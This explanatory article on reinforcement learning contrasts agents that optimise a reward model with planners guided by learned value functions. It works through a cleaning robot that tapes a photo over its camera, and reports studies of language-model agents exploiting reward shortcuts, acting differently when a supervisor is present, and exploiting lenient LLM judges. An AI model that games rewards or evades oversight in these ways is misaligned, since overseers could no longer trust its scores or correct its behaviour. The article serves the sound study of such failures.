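# Optimising a reward model versus planning by a learned value estimate

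## Reward, reward models, value functions and planning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. A training algorithm then makes actions with higher rewards more likely. In a game, the rules can supply the reward, but much of the work people want done, such as writing a useful answer or tidying a room, has no rules for scoring the result. Developers therefore often train a second network, a reward model, on human judgements and use it to supply the reward instead of a person.

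An agent trained this way could learn to choose plans in either of two ways. It could choose the plan it expects the reward model to score highest, or it could choose the plan whose outcome rates best under its value function, which is its own learned estimate of future reward, without predicting the reward model's score. The two methods tend to pick the same plan in situations that training covered well, but they can pick different plans in situations that training never reached, where the reward model is also most likely to be wrong.

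### Reward

A reward is a number that a learning agent receives after an action. The training algorithm uses it to adjust the agent. For example, a robot in a maze might get 0 for an ordinary step and 1 for the step that reaches the exit. Its first movements are close to random. Once it reaches the exit by chance, the algorithm makes the choices that led there more likely, and over many attempts the route gets shorter. The rule that links each situation to an action is the agent's policy, and learning means changing that rule.

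An early move can matter as much as the last one, so the algorithm works with the total of the rewards, called the return, rather than with single rewards. The return usually gives less weight to later rewards. If R₁ is the next reward and R₂ the one after it, the return is R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

All of this assumes that somebody can write down the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. It is unclear what formula over the robot's sensor readings would measure success, and a rough formula often produces behaviour that scores well but satisfies nobody. Having a person give every reward instead would take far too much human time, because these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

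### Training a reward model on comparisons

Christiano and colleagues proposed asking people for a small number of judgements and training a reward model to predict the rest. Three processes ran at the same time. The agent acted in an Atari game or a simulated robot body, and a standard algorithm adjusted its policy towards higher predicted reward. Software took pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and showed them to a person, who marked one clip as better, called them equal or declined to compare them. The reward model learned to reproduce those choices. Contractors needed three to five seconds for an average pair, so a task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

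If the reward model gives two clips the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). This is the Bradley–Terry model, a logistic model of comparisons. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a three-point lead about 95%. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle, using the gap between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other. Training changes the network to make people's actual choices more probable under the formula. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because human raters make mistakes even on obvious pairs.

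The formula uses only the difference between scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that adding the same constant to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so a score of 4 has meaning only relative to another score.

For chatbots, people compare two written responses to the same prompt instead of two clips. Developers usually start from an existing language model and add a small output layer (a linear head) that converts the model's internal representation of the prompt and response into one number. They then measure accuracy as the share of pairs held back from training in which the response people preferred gets the higher score.

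### Unfamiliar inputs and edge cases

Comparisons constrain a reward model's scores for inputs similar to the ones people compared. The neural network also scores every other input, and those scores depend on how it happens to generalise.

Two networks trained on identical data can generalise differently to unfamiliar inputs. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained pairs of reward models from the same six language models, with the same preference data and training objective. In each pair, one model computed its score with a linear head, and the other computed it from how much more probable the response had become under the trained language model than under a reference model. The version with the linear head usually ranked test responses more accurately when they were paraphrased or translated, but the version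 without it did as well or better on mathematics and code, which the training data did not represent. The largest language model had eight billion parameters, so the size of the gap may differ in larger systems.

Reinforcement learning also tends to move a policy away from the responses its reward model learned from. Those responses came from an earlier policy, and the current policy moves further from them with each round of training. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a common problem in which the reward model becomes inaccurate on the current policy's responses. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) adds that the scores can become easier to exploit, and advises engineers to watch for examples with unusually high reward and weak support from independent checks.

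An edge case is an input on which the reward model's score is far from what its designers intended. Suppose a reward model for table-cleaning learned from clips in which every clean table was one even colour and every dirty one had crumbs and plates. If a robot throws a sheet over the mess, the table becomes one even colour, and the reward model may score it as clean. Most edge cases, including this one, differ from anything in the training data. A few can closely resemble the training data, because the reward model learns mistakes that raters make repeatedly.

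Updating the reward model as the agent's behaviour changes can help. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour throughout training kept it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* reports faster training and better results on held-out prompts when the reward model adapts to the policy's recent responses, without new human labels. Both methods rely on behaviour the agent has already shown, so a new exploit can still earn a high score the first time the agent tries it.

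### Value functions

Reward scores what happened, while a value function is the agent's own learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation or plan. A chess player who gives up a queen to force checkmate four moves later gets no reward at the moment of the sacrifice, but the position now has a high value because a win is almost certain. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* contrasts the question for a reward model, "How good is this whole answer?", with the question for a value function, "How much reward remains from here?"

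In the maze, with γ at 0.9 and a robot that heads straight for the exit, the square beside the exit has a value of 1. The square before that has a value of 0.9, because the same reward is one step further off, and the next has 0.81. These numbers satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = E[R + γV(s′)]

Here s is the current situation, R the next reward, s′ the next situation, and E an average over everything that might happen, including the agent's own choices. In words, the value of a situation equals, on average, the next reward plus the discounted value of the next situation.

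An agent seldom knows the true values and has to learn them. After each step it forms a target, which is the reward it has just received plus the discounted estimate for its new situation. It then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the target:

V ← V + α(target − V)

The learning rate α sets what fraction of the gap between the current estimate and the target each update closes. Say the robot stands three moves from the exit, on a square with an estimated value of 0.50, and steps onto a square with an estimate of 0.90. The reward is 0, so the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81. With α at 0.1, the new estimate for the first square is 0.50 + 0.1 × (0.81 − 0.50) = 0.531. Further visits bring it closer to 0.81.

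The target includes a value estimate, so an error in one square's value spreads to the squares before it until later experience corrects it. If a reward model supplies the reward R, the value function learns to predict that model's scores, including its mistakes in situations the agent has been through. The value function extrapolates to situations the agent has never met, much as the reward model does, but from different data.

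A value also depends on what the agent does next. A winning endgame has a lower value for a player who will probably blunder it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that a value function's training targets usually come from the current policy's behaviour, so they shift when the policy does. In language model training, the value function mostly serves as a baseline. The algorithm subtracts the value function's forecast from the return that followed, and makes the choices that did better than forecast more likely.

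### Planning with imagined futures

An agent plans when it considers possible futures before it acts. For this it needs a world model, which predicts what would follow from an action. A typical cycle runs as follows:

1. The agent takes a candidate sequence of actions.
2. The world model predicts the situation after the first action, then predicts from that prediction to the next, and so on. The resulting sequence of imagined future steps is a rollout.
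3. Some function scores the rollout.
4. After many rollouts, the agent carries out the first action of the best one, observes the real result and plans again.

Not every predictor can do the second step. The McGill University lecture slides *Model-Based RL* distinguish models that can generate specific next situations from models that predict only the average one. The average is simple to learn but generally too blurry to use for predicting further ahead. For example, if a driver passes a tree on the left half the time and on the right half the time, the average path runs into the tree.

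The third step is difficult because an imagined action brings no actual reward. The essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes an agent that cannot query the real source of its reward about hypothetical cases and can learn about that source only by observing it in operation. Such an agent scores rollouts with two learned estimates, a prediction of the reward on each imagined step and a value function for what lies beyond. (The essay calls the first a "reward model", but it sits inside the agent and supplies no reward for training.) According to the essay, one reason to have both is that a value function alone cannot show whether a sudden drop in value between two imagined steps means that its estimates are inconsistent or that the agent has just collected a reward. In the maze, for example, value correctly falls from 1 to 0 when the robot leaves through the exit, because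 it has collected its reward.

The score of a k-step rollout is the discounted sum of its predicted rewards plus γᵏ times the estimated value of its final state.

Chess shows why that last term is hard to do without. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so there are about 600 trillion possible sequences of ten moves, counting both players' moves. Good programs discard most of them early but still cannot follow every promising line to checkmate. The rules give no reward until the game is over, so if the search stopped at move ten and counted only rewards, nearly every line would score zero and the program would have no basis for choosing among them. It therefore has to estimate the value of the positions where the search stops. Older chess programs did this with hand-written formulas that gave points for pieces and their placement, whereas AlphaZero and MuZero, two later game-playing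 programs, learned the estimate.

Some programs partly avoid this by finishing each imagined game quickly with a crude policy and averaging the results. This method greatly improved computer Go before learned value functions were introduced, but it needs games that end within a reasonable time. The average is itself a value estimate, computed during the search and based on crude play. Deeper search relies less on the final estimate but more on the world model. Wider search has a different drawback, known as the optimiser's curse, in which the option with the highest estimate tends to be one whose estimate is too high.

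### Acting without an explicit search

A trained policy is a mapping from situations to actions that training has adjusted towards higher reward. It may or may not plan or represent reward. For example, a chess policy network can take in the board and output a move in a single pass, without searching through continuations or scoring outcomes. Training used the reward model and value function, but the network can run without them afterwards.

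An agent can also plan only during training. The Dyna algorithm applies the same update rule to real steps and to imagined steps from a world model. *Model-Based RL* reproduces a classic test in a maze of 47 squares, in which agents differed only in how many imagined steps they practised for each real one. All of them took about 1,700 steps to find the exit the first time. After that, the agents with more imagined practice improved much faster, and the agent with none was by far the slowest. The imagined steps had improved the stored values, which the agents could then look up to choose their moves.

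A program with no search procedure may still plan. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* observes that a network trained without a world model might learn to plan ahead internally, and that any goal it then pursued might not match the reward. In an agent with separate parts, engineers can at least locate the value function in the computer's memory, even if they cannot interpret what it has learned.

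## Two objectives: a high reward-model score and a highly valued outcome

An agent that plans has to rank the outcomes it predicts. A reward-model optimiser ranks them by the score it expects the reward model to give. It might run a copy of the reward model on each predicted outcome, or estimate the score from what it knows about the reward model. A value-guided planner ranks the outcomes with its current value function and chooses the plan with the highest-rated one. The reward model affects that choice only through its past scores, which shaped the value function.

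If the developers replace the reward model, a reward-model optimiser that has information about the change will immediately rank its plans differently. A value-guided planner will keep its old ranking until rewards from the new model have altered its value function.

### One formula for both

For a plan imagined H steps ahead, the score is

Σₖ₌₀^(H−1) γᵏ r̂(sₖ, aₖ) + γ^H V̂(s_H)

This is the rollout score from earlier, written in symbols. On imagined step k, the agent is in situation sₖ and takes action aₖ. The function r̂ gives the reward for that step, and V̂ is the value function. The hats mean that either quantity may be an estimate.

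Here s₀ is the situation that the option being considered would lead to, such as the position after a chess move. (If s₀ were the present situation, every option would get the same score at H = 0.) An option can be much larger than one move, as long as the world model can predict where it leads.

At H = 0 there are no steps to add up, so the score is V̂(s₀) and the agent is a value-guided planner. When H is large and r̂ is the real reward model, the reward model determines nearly the whole score, and the agent is a reward-model optimiser. Most real planners fall between these two cases. They simulate some steps, score those with r̂, and use V̂ to estimate the value of what follows.

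A robot at a fork in a maze shows how H can change a decision. The step that reaches the exit earns 1, every other step earns 0, and γ is 0.9. The first square of the left corridor is three moves from the exit, so its true value is 0.81, but the robot has rarely been there and estimates only 0.40. The first square of the right corridor is six moves from the exit, and the robot has correctly learned its value of 0.59.

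At H = 0 the robot values the left corridor at 0.40 and the right at 0.59, so it turns right. At H = 3 the imagined walk down the left corridor reaches the exit on the third move and scores 0.81. Three moves down the right corridor earn nothing but end on a square with a value of 0.81, which adds 0.9³ × 0.81 = 0.59, so the robot now turns left. Looking further ahead corrected for the mistake in V̂ because r̂ was the maze's real rule. If the mistake had been in r̂, looking further ahead would have given that mistake more influence.

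V̂ loses influence more slowly as γ approaches 1. Its weight, γ^H, falls below 1% after 44 steps when γ is 0.9 and after 459 steps when γ is 0.99. Board games usually have no discounting, so V̂ stops mattering only when the imagined game reaches its end.

### Where game-playing programs fall

| System | What scores the imagined steps | How far it looks | What V̂ does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model optimiser | The reward model | To the end of the plan | Little or nothing |
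| Exhaustive search | The rules of the game | To the end of every possible game | Nothing |
| AlphaZero | The rules of the game | Varies from line to line | Scores most of the positions where search stops |
| MuZero | A learned prediction of reward | Varies from line to line | Scores the positions where search stops |
| Value-guided planner | Nothing | No further than the outcome (H = 0) | Scores every outcome |

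Exhaustive search follows every line of play to the end and works backwards from the results. A computer can do this for noughts and crosses in a moment. The search needs no value estimate, because the rules determine the result of every finished game. If we replace the rules with a reward model that can score every imagined future, the same procedure becomes a reward-model optimiser.

AlphaZero searches far more selectively. For each position, its neural network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. To choose a move, the program runs many simulations. Each starts at the current position and follows moves that have done well so far, or that the network gives a high probability, until it reaches a new position. The network estimates the result from there, and the program includes that estimate in the average for every move on the path. For example, if a move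 averages 0.60 after three simulations and the fourth returns 0.20, the new average is (3 × 0.60 + 0.20)/4 = 0.50. When a simulation reaches the end of the game, the program uses the real result instead of the network's estimate. After the simulations, it plays a move that they visited often, usually the most visited one.

The formula only approximates AlphaZero, because H differs from one line to the next, the opponent chooses half the moves, and the program averages over lines instead of taking the best one. It does show that scores come from both V̂ and the rules of the game. During training AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move, and a typical chess position has about 900 ways to play the next two moves. V̂ therefore supplies nearly every score in the opening, though the rules supply many of them near checkmate.

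The original AlphaGo, a Go program, relied less on its value estimate because it combined the estimate with the results of quick games it played to the end from the same position. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, did not use these games and was the stronger player, so a program can improve while relying more on its value estimate.

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) points out that strong play need not be perfect play. It studies the gap between the two in Connect Four and Chomp, a game in which players take turns biting pieces off a chocolate bar. Mathematicians can work out the exact value of a position in both games, so researchers can compare AlphaZero's play with the correct answer. In chess and Go, they can do this only in simple endings.

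MuZero searches with a world model learned from experience instead of the rules of the game, and it predicts both a reward and a value for each imagined step. Its r̂ is therefore a learned estimate, like V̂, and a longer search relies more on r̂ and less on V̂. Even an endless search would find the plan with the highest predicted reward, which might not be the plan that would actually earn the most. In situations unlike any that MuZero has experienced, both r̂ and V̂ have to extrapolate.

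DreamerV3, a later system that also learns from imagined experience, predicts about 16 steps ahead and uses a value estimate for rewards after that. With γ at 0.99, V̂ would still have 85% of its full weight at that point.

### Three meanings of "hill-climbing a reward model"

Hill-climbing means making small changes to something and keeping those that raise a score. People who say an AI system "hill-climbs a reward model" can mean any of three processes.

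One kind of reward-model optimiser searches over plans or answers and uses the reward model to score them. In best-of-n sampling, for example, a language model writes 16 answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the program returns the highest-scoring one. The language model doesn't change during this process and may have no information about the scores. The combined system is still a reward-model optimiser, though it can only choose from those 16 answers.

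The phrase can also refer to training, in which an algorithm adjusts a policy by gradient steps. The policy π produces an answer, the reward model gives it a reward R, and the algorithm changes the policy's parameters θ:

θ ← θ + α(R − b) ∇log π(answer | prompt)

The gradient ∇log π is the direction of change that raises the probability of this answer fastest. The baseline b is the forecast that the algorithm subtracts from the reward. The reward only sets the size and direction of the step, and the policy does not need it as an input.

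Finally, the agent itself may aim at a high score. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, AI safety researcher Alex Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. In his example, the agent would give up eating a pizza if it could get the reward without eating it. An agent can meet this definition without representing reward explicitly or searching for it. Turner later added a note that the essay is about policy-gradient algorithms that learn without a world model, the kind of training just described.

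A developer could train a chatbot by gradient steps to score well on a reward model, then return whichever of 16 answers the reward model scores highest, without the chatbot itself aiming at a high score. Evidence that a company optimises hard against a reward model is therefore not, by itself, evidence about the aims of the chatbot it trains.

### What is a planner trying to maximise?

Steven Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* argues that a planner that consults a learned value function is trying to maximise that function. Such an agent usually cannot check an imagined future against the real source of reward, so its plans aim at whatever its value function rates highly. Byrnes gives AlphaZero as an example, except when the game is about to end.

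Byrnes expects the same of more general agents. He cannot see how engineers would build an external reward function that could score an AI scientist's half-formed idea for a new kind of microscope, but he can easily imagine a learned value function doing so.

This part of his argument is weaker when the reward model reads text. A reward model for chatbots will score any written description, including one of an unfinished idea for a microscope. The score might poorly predict the reward for the finished instrument, but an agent could still use it to plan.

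Turner's view depends on which part of a system does most of the optimising. If that part is a tree search that scores its final positions by reward, he agrees that the system optimises reward. He also accepts this description of AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run, but not of AlphaZero. AlphaZero's network learned from past rewards, and search improves on the network's judgements, but Turner doesn't think this shows that the whole system pursues reward. It might instead pursue something that accompanied reward during training, such as winning or capturing pieces. He adds that AlphaZero is extremely strong even without its search.

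A critic of Turner's position replied that AlphaZero optimises reward and the value network only saves time. With enough search, the tree would include every possible game, the rules would score every ending, and errors in the network's estimates would no longer matter. The critic added that Go and chess programs give up territory or pieces when they are ahead to make victory safer, as one would expect of a program that is rewarded for winning but not for winning by more.

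The argument about unlimited search is correct for a finite game with exact rules, but AlphaZero never searches that far. Programs play cautiously when they are ahead, but this does not show which side is right. Both sides would predict the same moves, because a value network trained only on wins and losses would also rate a safe small lead above a risky large one.

A better test would make r̂ and V̂ disagree. Suppose engineers train a value network on ordinary chess and then change the rules so that a player also wins by moving the king to the centre. If the search reaches such a win, the program will score it under the new rules and play for it. If the win lies beyond the search, the program will evaluate the position as ordinary chess and probably keep its king in the corner. It would optimise the actual reward within its search depth and its learned estimate beyond that, so how well either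 description fits depends on how far the program can search.

### When the objectives coincide

The true value function V* gives the total discounted reward an agent would collect from a situation if it acted as well as possible. Suppose V̂ equals V*, r̂ matches the real rewards, the world model is correct and nothing happens by chance. The best continuation from s₀ then scores V*(s₀) at every H, so the two kinds of agent agree on the best plan. This is why the right-hand corridor in the maze scored 0.59 at both H = 0 and H = 3.

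This holds even if V̂ does not resemble the reward model. A correct value can be very different from the immediate reward, as in the queen sacrifice.

Q-learning is a standard algorithm with a proof that its estimates become correct under certain conditions. It stores a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, as an estimate of the reward that follows from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it updates the number:

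Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

This is the earlier update for V, except that the target uses the highest estimate among the actions a′ available in the new situation. For rewards within fixed limits and γ below 1, the estimates converge to the true values if:

- the agent keeps a table with a separate entry for every situation and action, so that updating one entry leaves the others alone;
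- it tries every action in every situation again and again without end;
- the step sizes α for each entry add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number;
- the environment is fixed, so the chances of each next situation and reward depend only on the current situation and action.

The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … meets the requirement on step sizes. Its sum grows without limit, so the estimate can recover from any bad starting value. The squares add up to about 1.64, so the later steps are small enough for random variation to average out. With a constant step size, the estimate would keep moving up and down if the rewards were random.

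Byrnes expects general agents to violate these conditions because their environment changes and they have far too many possible actions to try them all. Some actions are also irreversible. A robot that can practise falling down the stairs repeatedly in simulation may break the first time it falls in reality. Tables also quickly become impossibly large. There are about 10³⁰ possible black-and-white images of only 10 by 10 pixels, so practical systems use neural networks, in which learning about one situation changes the estimates for others.

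Updating the reward model on the agent's latest behaviour, as Christiano and colleagues did, violates the requirement of a fixed environment, because the values that the value function has to learn change as the reward model does.

These conditions are sufficient for convergence, but an agent may do well without meeting them. A chess network, for example, can give good estimates for positions it has never seen. But a general agent has no guarantee that its estimates will be accurate, particularly in situations its training never reached.

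Convergence also does not show that the rewards were the right ones. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) gives the example of a learner whose real target is healthy eating but whose reward signal responds to sugar. Its value estimates will not converge to the value of healthy eating, however long it learns. A consistent mistake in a reward model has the same effect.

### Belief or desire?

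The value function is trained to predict reward, but the planner uses it to rank outcomes, the role desires play in ordinary explanations of behaviour. Viewing it as a prediction leads to different expectations than viewing it as a desire once the agent learns about reward without experiencing it.

Suppose a warehouse robot has learned to give a high value to parcels being on the loading dock. It then reads a notice that the reward model will now also give points for stacking empty pallets, which it has not rewarded before.

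If V̂ works as a belief about future reward, the notice is evidence, so the robot should immediately raise its estimate for stacked pallets and start stacking them that morning. If V̂ works as a desire, the robot can understand the notice and correctly predict that pallets would bring reward, but it still rates stacked pallets as low as before and goes on moving parcels. Its rating for pallets will rise only if it happens to stack some and training responds to the reward.

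Now suppose the notice is that parcels no longer earn any reward. On the belief reading, the robot stops delivering them as soon as it reads the notice. On the desire reading, it carries on, and each unrewarded delivery lowers its estimate a little. If the estimate starts at 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and no later reward follows, the estimate falls below 0.5 after seven deliveries. If the developers have switched learning off, the estimate doesn't fall, so the robot keeps delivering parcels indefinitely.

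Byrnes defends the desire reading. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes an agent that begins with no desires. A separate updating process, which follows simple rules and has no understanding of the world, edits the agent's desires. If the agent gives an outcome 10 points of desire and the reward turns out to be −5, the process lowers the rating of whatever the agent was thinking about. When the agent predicts a reward correctly, there is no error, so the process changes nothing.

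Byrnes illustrates this with candy. A child learns that eating candy feels good and comes to want it. Years later, the same person learns that certain brain signals accompany the reward and predict it just as well. The person does not automatically come to want those signals, because the idea of candy already predicted the reward, so the reward was no longer a surprise that could create a new desire.

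However, the essay defines the value function as part of the agent's predictive model and has the agent choose actions that it predicts will bring high rewards, which makes the value function sound more like a belief. Byrnes also allows the agent to notice during an imagined rollout that its value function conflicts with its reward predictions, and to change one to fit the other. Thinking alone can therefore alter V̂ to some extent, but in his account only the process driven by actual rewards can systematically direct the agent's desires towards particular things in the world.

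What the warehouse robot does may depend on how its parts are connected. If reading the notice changes r̂, a robot that plans with H = 1 or more can start stacking pallets immediately, even though V̂ is unchanged. If r̂ changes only through rewards the robot has received, as in a game-playing program like MuZero, the notice doesn't affect any plan's score. A robot that plans with H = 0 doesn't use r̂ to rank plans, so the notice would have to change V̂ directly to affect its choice.

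In another version of the belief reading, reward is evidence of something else. De Font-Reaulx proposes that natural agents aim at what he calls basic value, a quantity their minds represent and try to estimate. Reward signals provide information about basic value, much as light on the retina provides information about an object's distance. Reasoning can provide information too. Someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, without having eaten it.

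An agent of this kind would want to know why pallets had started to earn points. Suppose it starts with a 20% credence that stacked pallets have basic value. If it thinks the notice is nine times as likely to appear when they do as when they don't, Bayes' rule raises that credence to about 69%, and pallets become worth considerably more to it. If it then learns that the points come from a software fault that would have occurred either way, its credence returns to 20%. An agent with beliefs about reward alone would stack the pallets in both cases, as long as the points kept coming.

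De Font-Reaulx offers this as an account of natural agents and says that standard reinforcement learning uses reward as both the learning signal and the target. He shows mathematically that an ordinary value-learning rule can converge on basic value if the reward signal is right on average. An agent with only this rule would still not revise its estimates after reading a notice. It would also need a separate inference process, which an engineer would have to build or training would have to produce.

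An experimenter cannot conclude that an agent's value function is a belief about reward just because the agent changes course immediately. Byrnes describes a design in which learned functions predict the physical effects of a plan, such as how much food it will bring, and a simpler function turns those predictions into a rating. The simpler function adds points to plans that lead to a large meal when the agent is hungry and subtracts points from them when it is full. The agent can therefore stop eating without having learned anything new about reward. To test whether the value function is a belief about reward, an experimenter would have to tell the agent about a change in reward while keeping its other needs and circumstances the same, and see what it does before any new reward arrives.

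## How each kind of agent meets a flaw in the reward model

A hypothetical cleaning robot with three possible actions illustrates how the two kinds of agent respond differently to the same flaw. The numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic. In each one-step episode, the robot enters a dirty room, takes one action and receives a score from a reward model whose input is the robot's camera image. A caretaker then dirties the room again and removes anything stuck to the camera.

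| Action | Reward model's score | Robot's value estimate at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | 5 | 5 |
| Tape a photo of a clean room over the camera | 10 | 0.2 (never tried) |
| Wax the floor | 1 | 8 |

The designers want the robot to clean, so two of these numbers are badly wrong. The reward model gives the photo a 10, which makes the photo an edge case. The robot gives waxing an 8, which is an error in its value function, perhaps left over from earlier work in a showroom where shiny floors scored well.

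### What each robot does

A reward-model optimiser predicts the outcome of each of the three actions and scores each outcome with the reward model. Taping the photo over the camera scores highest, so the robot does this in the first episode and every later one. It needs no practice because it can compute the score without trying the action.

The robot does have to consider the photo, though. With three actions it can check them all, but a larger system may score only the plans that another component proposes. If a language model proposes 16 plans per episode and each has a 1% chance of being the photo, the photo comes up in about 15% of episodes. If the chance were one in a billion, the photo would almost never come up, and the robot would go on cleaning. A search that keeps adjusting a plan to raise its score could find much rarer flaws than one that picks from a list.

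A value-guided planner starts by waxing the floor, which it rates at 8. The reward is 1, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate falls to 8 + 0.1 × (1 − 8) = 7.3. After n episodes of waxing, the estimate is 1 + 7 × 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.13 after five episodes and 4.72 after six. Cleaning, with an estimate of 5, is now rated highest, so the robot cleans from the seventh episode on. Cleaning earns a reward of 5, so its estimate does not change.

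The photo still has an estimate of 0.2, so the planner has no reason to try it. Suppose a random movement leads the robot to tape up the photo in 1% of episodes. After k accidents the estimate is 10 − 9.8 × 0.9ᵏ, which is 4.79 after six and 5.31 after seven. Seven accidents take about 700 episodes on average. From then on the planner prefers the photo to cleaning and tapes it up every time.

The planner's error about the photo therefore delays the exploit without ruling it out. A higher learning rate shortens the delay. At a rate of 0.5, one accident raises the estimate to 5.1, so the average wait is only 100 episodes. A robot that met the conditions for Q-learning to converge would be certain to learn that the photo yields the most reward.

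### Which mistakes experience corrects

The planner is more likely to discover one of its two mistakes than the other, because its estimates determine what it experiences. It waxed the floor because it had overrated the wax, and the low reward exposed the error. It had also underrated the photo and so left it alone, which meant that only accidents could expose that mistake.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after the cat that sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too. They offered it as another explanation of why people and organisations seem averse to risk and change. Someone who has one bad experience with an option stops choosing it, and so never finds out whether the experience was typical.

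When people underrate an option, they usually miss an opportunity. The cleaning robot benefits from underrating the photo only because the photo is an exploit. Suppose the robot had a fourth action, steam cleaning, that the designers would like even better than ordinary cleaning. Steam cleaning scores 9, but the robot has never tried it and rates it at 0.2. The planner would ignore it just as it ignores the photo. It would need eight accidental tries to start preferring steam cleaning to ordinary cleaning, one more than it needs for the photo. If the designers made the robot experiment more to find better ways of cleaning, it would also find the photo sooner.

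Errors in the reward model are harder to correct. Each time the robot tapes up the photo, the reward model gives it 10, as anyone who had consulted the model would have expected. A thousand repetitions would only make the planner's value estimate match that score, without changing the score itself.

More exploration does not fix this. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models in small grid worlds with an observed reward used for training and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In one world, a shortcut crosses a tile that reduces the agent's reward only when a supervisor is present. A model with 14 billion parameters reached an observed reward of about 40 but a hidden score of only about 25. Prompting models to consider unexplored areas delayed their use of the shortcut but did not prevent it.

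Çağatan and Zhao blame a lack of exploration, because the models settled on the first profitable route they found. However, the shortcut earns more reward when the supervisor is absent, so an agent that had explored everything should also take it. In another of their worlds, the designers wanted the models to complete laps of a circuit, but the models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow for a reward of about 22. A larger model that completed laps, without any training in that world, earned about 24. Even if the trained models had tried laps, they would have gained little reward by switching.

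Correcting the reward model requires outside information, such as from a person who looks at what the robot did. If people review a random 1% of episodes, they have only about a 7% chance of seeing any of the planner's seven accidents. Once the planner tapes up the photo every time, they have a 63% chance of catching it within 100 episodes. The reward-model optimiser would be this easy to catch from the first episode. If a covered camera does no lasting harm, the optimiser's exploit will probably be discovered hundreds of episodes before the planner's.

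If the developers lowered the photo's score to 0, the reward-model optimiser would also stop immediately. A planner whose estimate for the photo had reached 10 would instead tape it up seven more times before the estimate dropped below 5.

### The flaws that a trained policy finds

A trained policy may not rank outcomes at all, but it too depends on what it happens to try. Suppose the robot's policy stores a number θ(a) for each action and chooses action a with probability π(a) = e^θ(a) / Σ e^θ(b), where the sum runs over all the actions. This is called a softmax policy. On average, a training step changes θ(a) in proportion to

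π(a) × (r(a) − r̄)

Here r(a) is the reward for the action and r̄ is the policy's average reward.

If the policy cleans 98% of the time and chooses each of the other actions 1% of the time, its average reward is 5.01, and the formula gives about 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 for the photo. If the photo has a probability of 10⁻⁹, the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁹, although the flaw in the reward model is just as large. That figure is an average over samples, and the policy would sample the photo only about once in a billion episodes.

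Training moves the policy only towards flaws that it samples. The change gets larger as the photo becomes more likely, so an exploit can spread slowly for a long time and then take over quickly. If we ignore waxing and use average updates with a step size of 0.1, a photo that starts at 1% passes 50% after about 110 updates. One that starts at 0.5% takes about 210, and one that starts at 10⁻⁹ takes about a billion.

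Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether these quantities predict which exploit a policy will find first. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems. Another language model served as the reward model and judged whether each answer matched the correct one. Such judges sometimes accept an answer that consists only of a curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". The researchers took 14 such patterns and measured how often each judge accepted them.

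The training algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The original policy produced the 14 patterns only 19 times in total across 174,760 responses. In three control runs, which started from policies that had not been trained on examples of the patterns, no exploit took hold within 300 training steps, even though these runs used the most vulnerable judge.

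For the other 33 main runs, the researchers first fine-tuned the policy on examples that included the patterns, each making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the data. Exploits took hold in 12 runs, and the first in each run was always the pattern with the highest product of two rates: how often the starting policy produced it and how often the judge accepted it. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only six of these runs, and the pattern the policy produced most often came first in only two. Doubling the product roughly halved the time before an exploit took hold, much as in the cleaning example.

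Exploits took hold only on hard problems. When the policy seldom solves a problem, its average reward is low, so r(a) − r̄ is large for any accepted exploit. Lyu and colleagues calculated that an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as much influence on hard problems as on easy ones. They also tried a version of their score that subtracts the average acceptance rate, as the formula above does, and divides by the spread of the rewards. This version was even better at distinguishing the patterns that took hold from those that did not.

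Blocking an exploit helped only briefly. In two further runs, the researchers had the judge reject the pattern that had emerged first in earlier runs, and a different exploit took hold after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. A later exploit could also replace the first. In three of four runs with only two planted patterns, the one the judge accepted more often had replaced the other by step 300. The experiment used one small policy with planted exploits, so it shows which available exploit becomes dominant but not how often an ordinary model would produce one.

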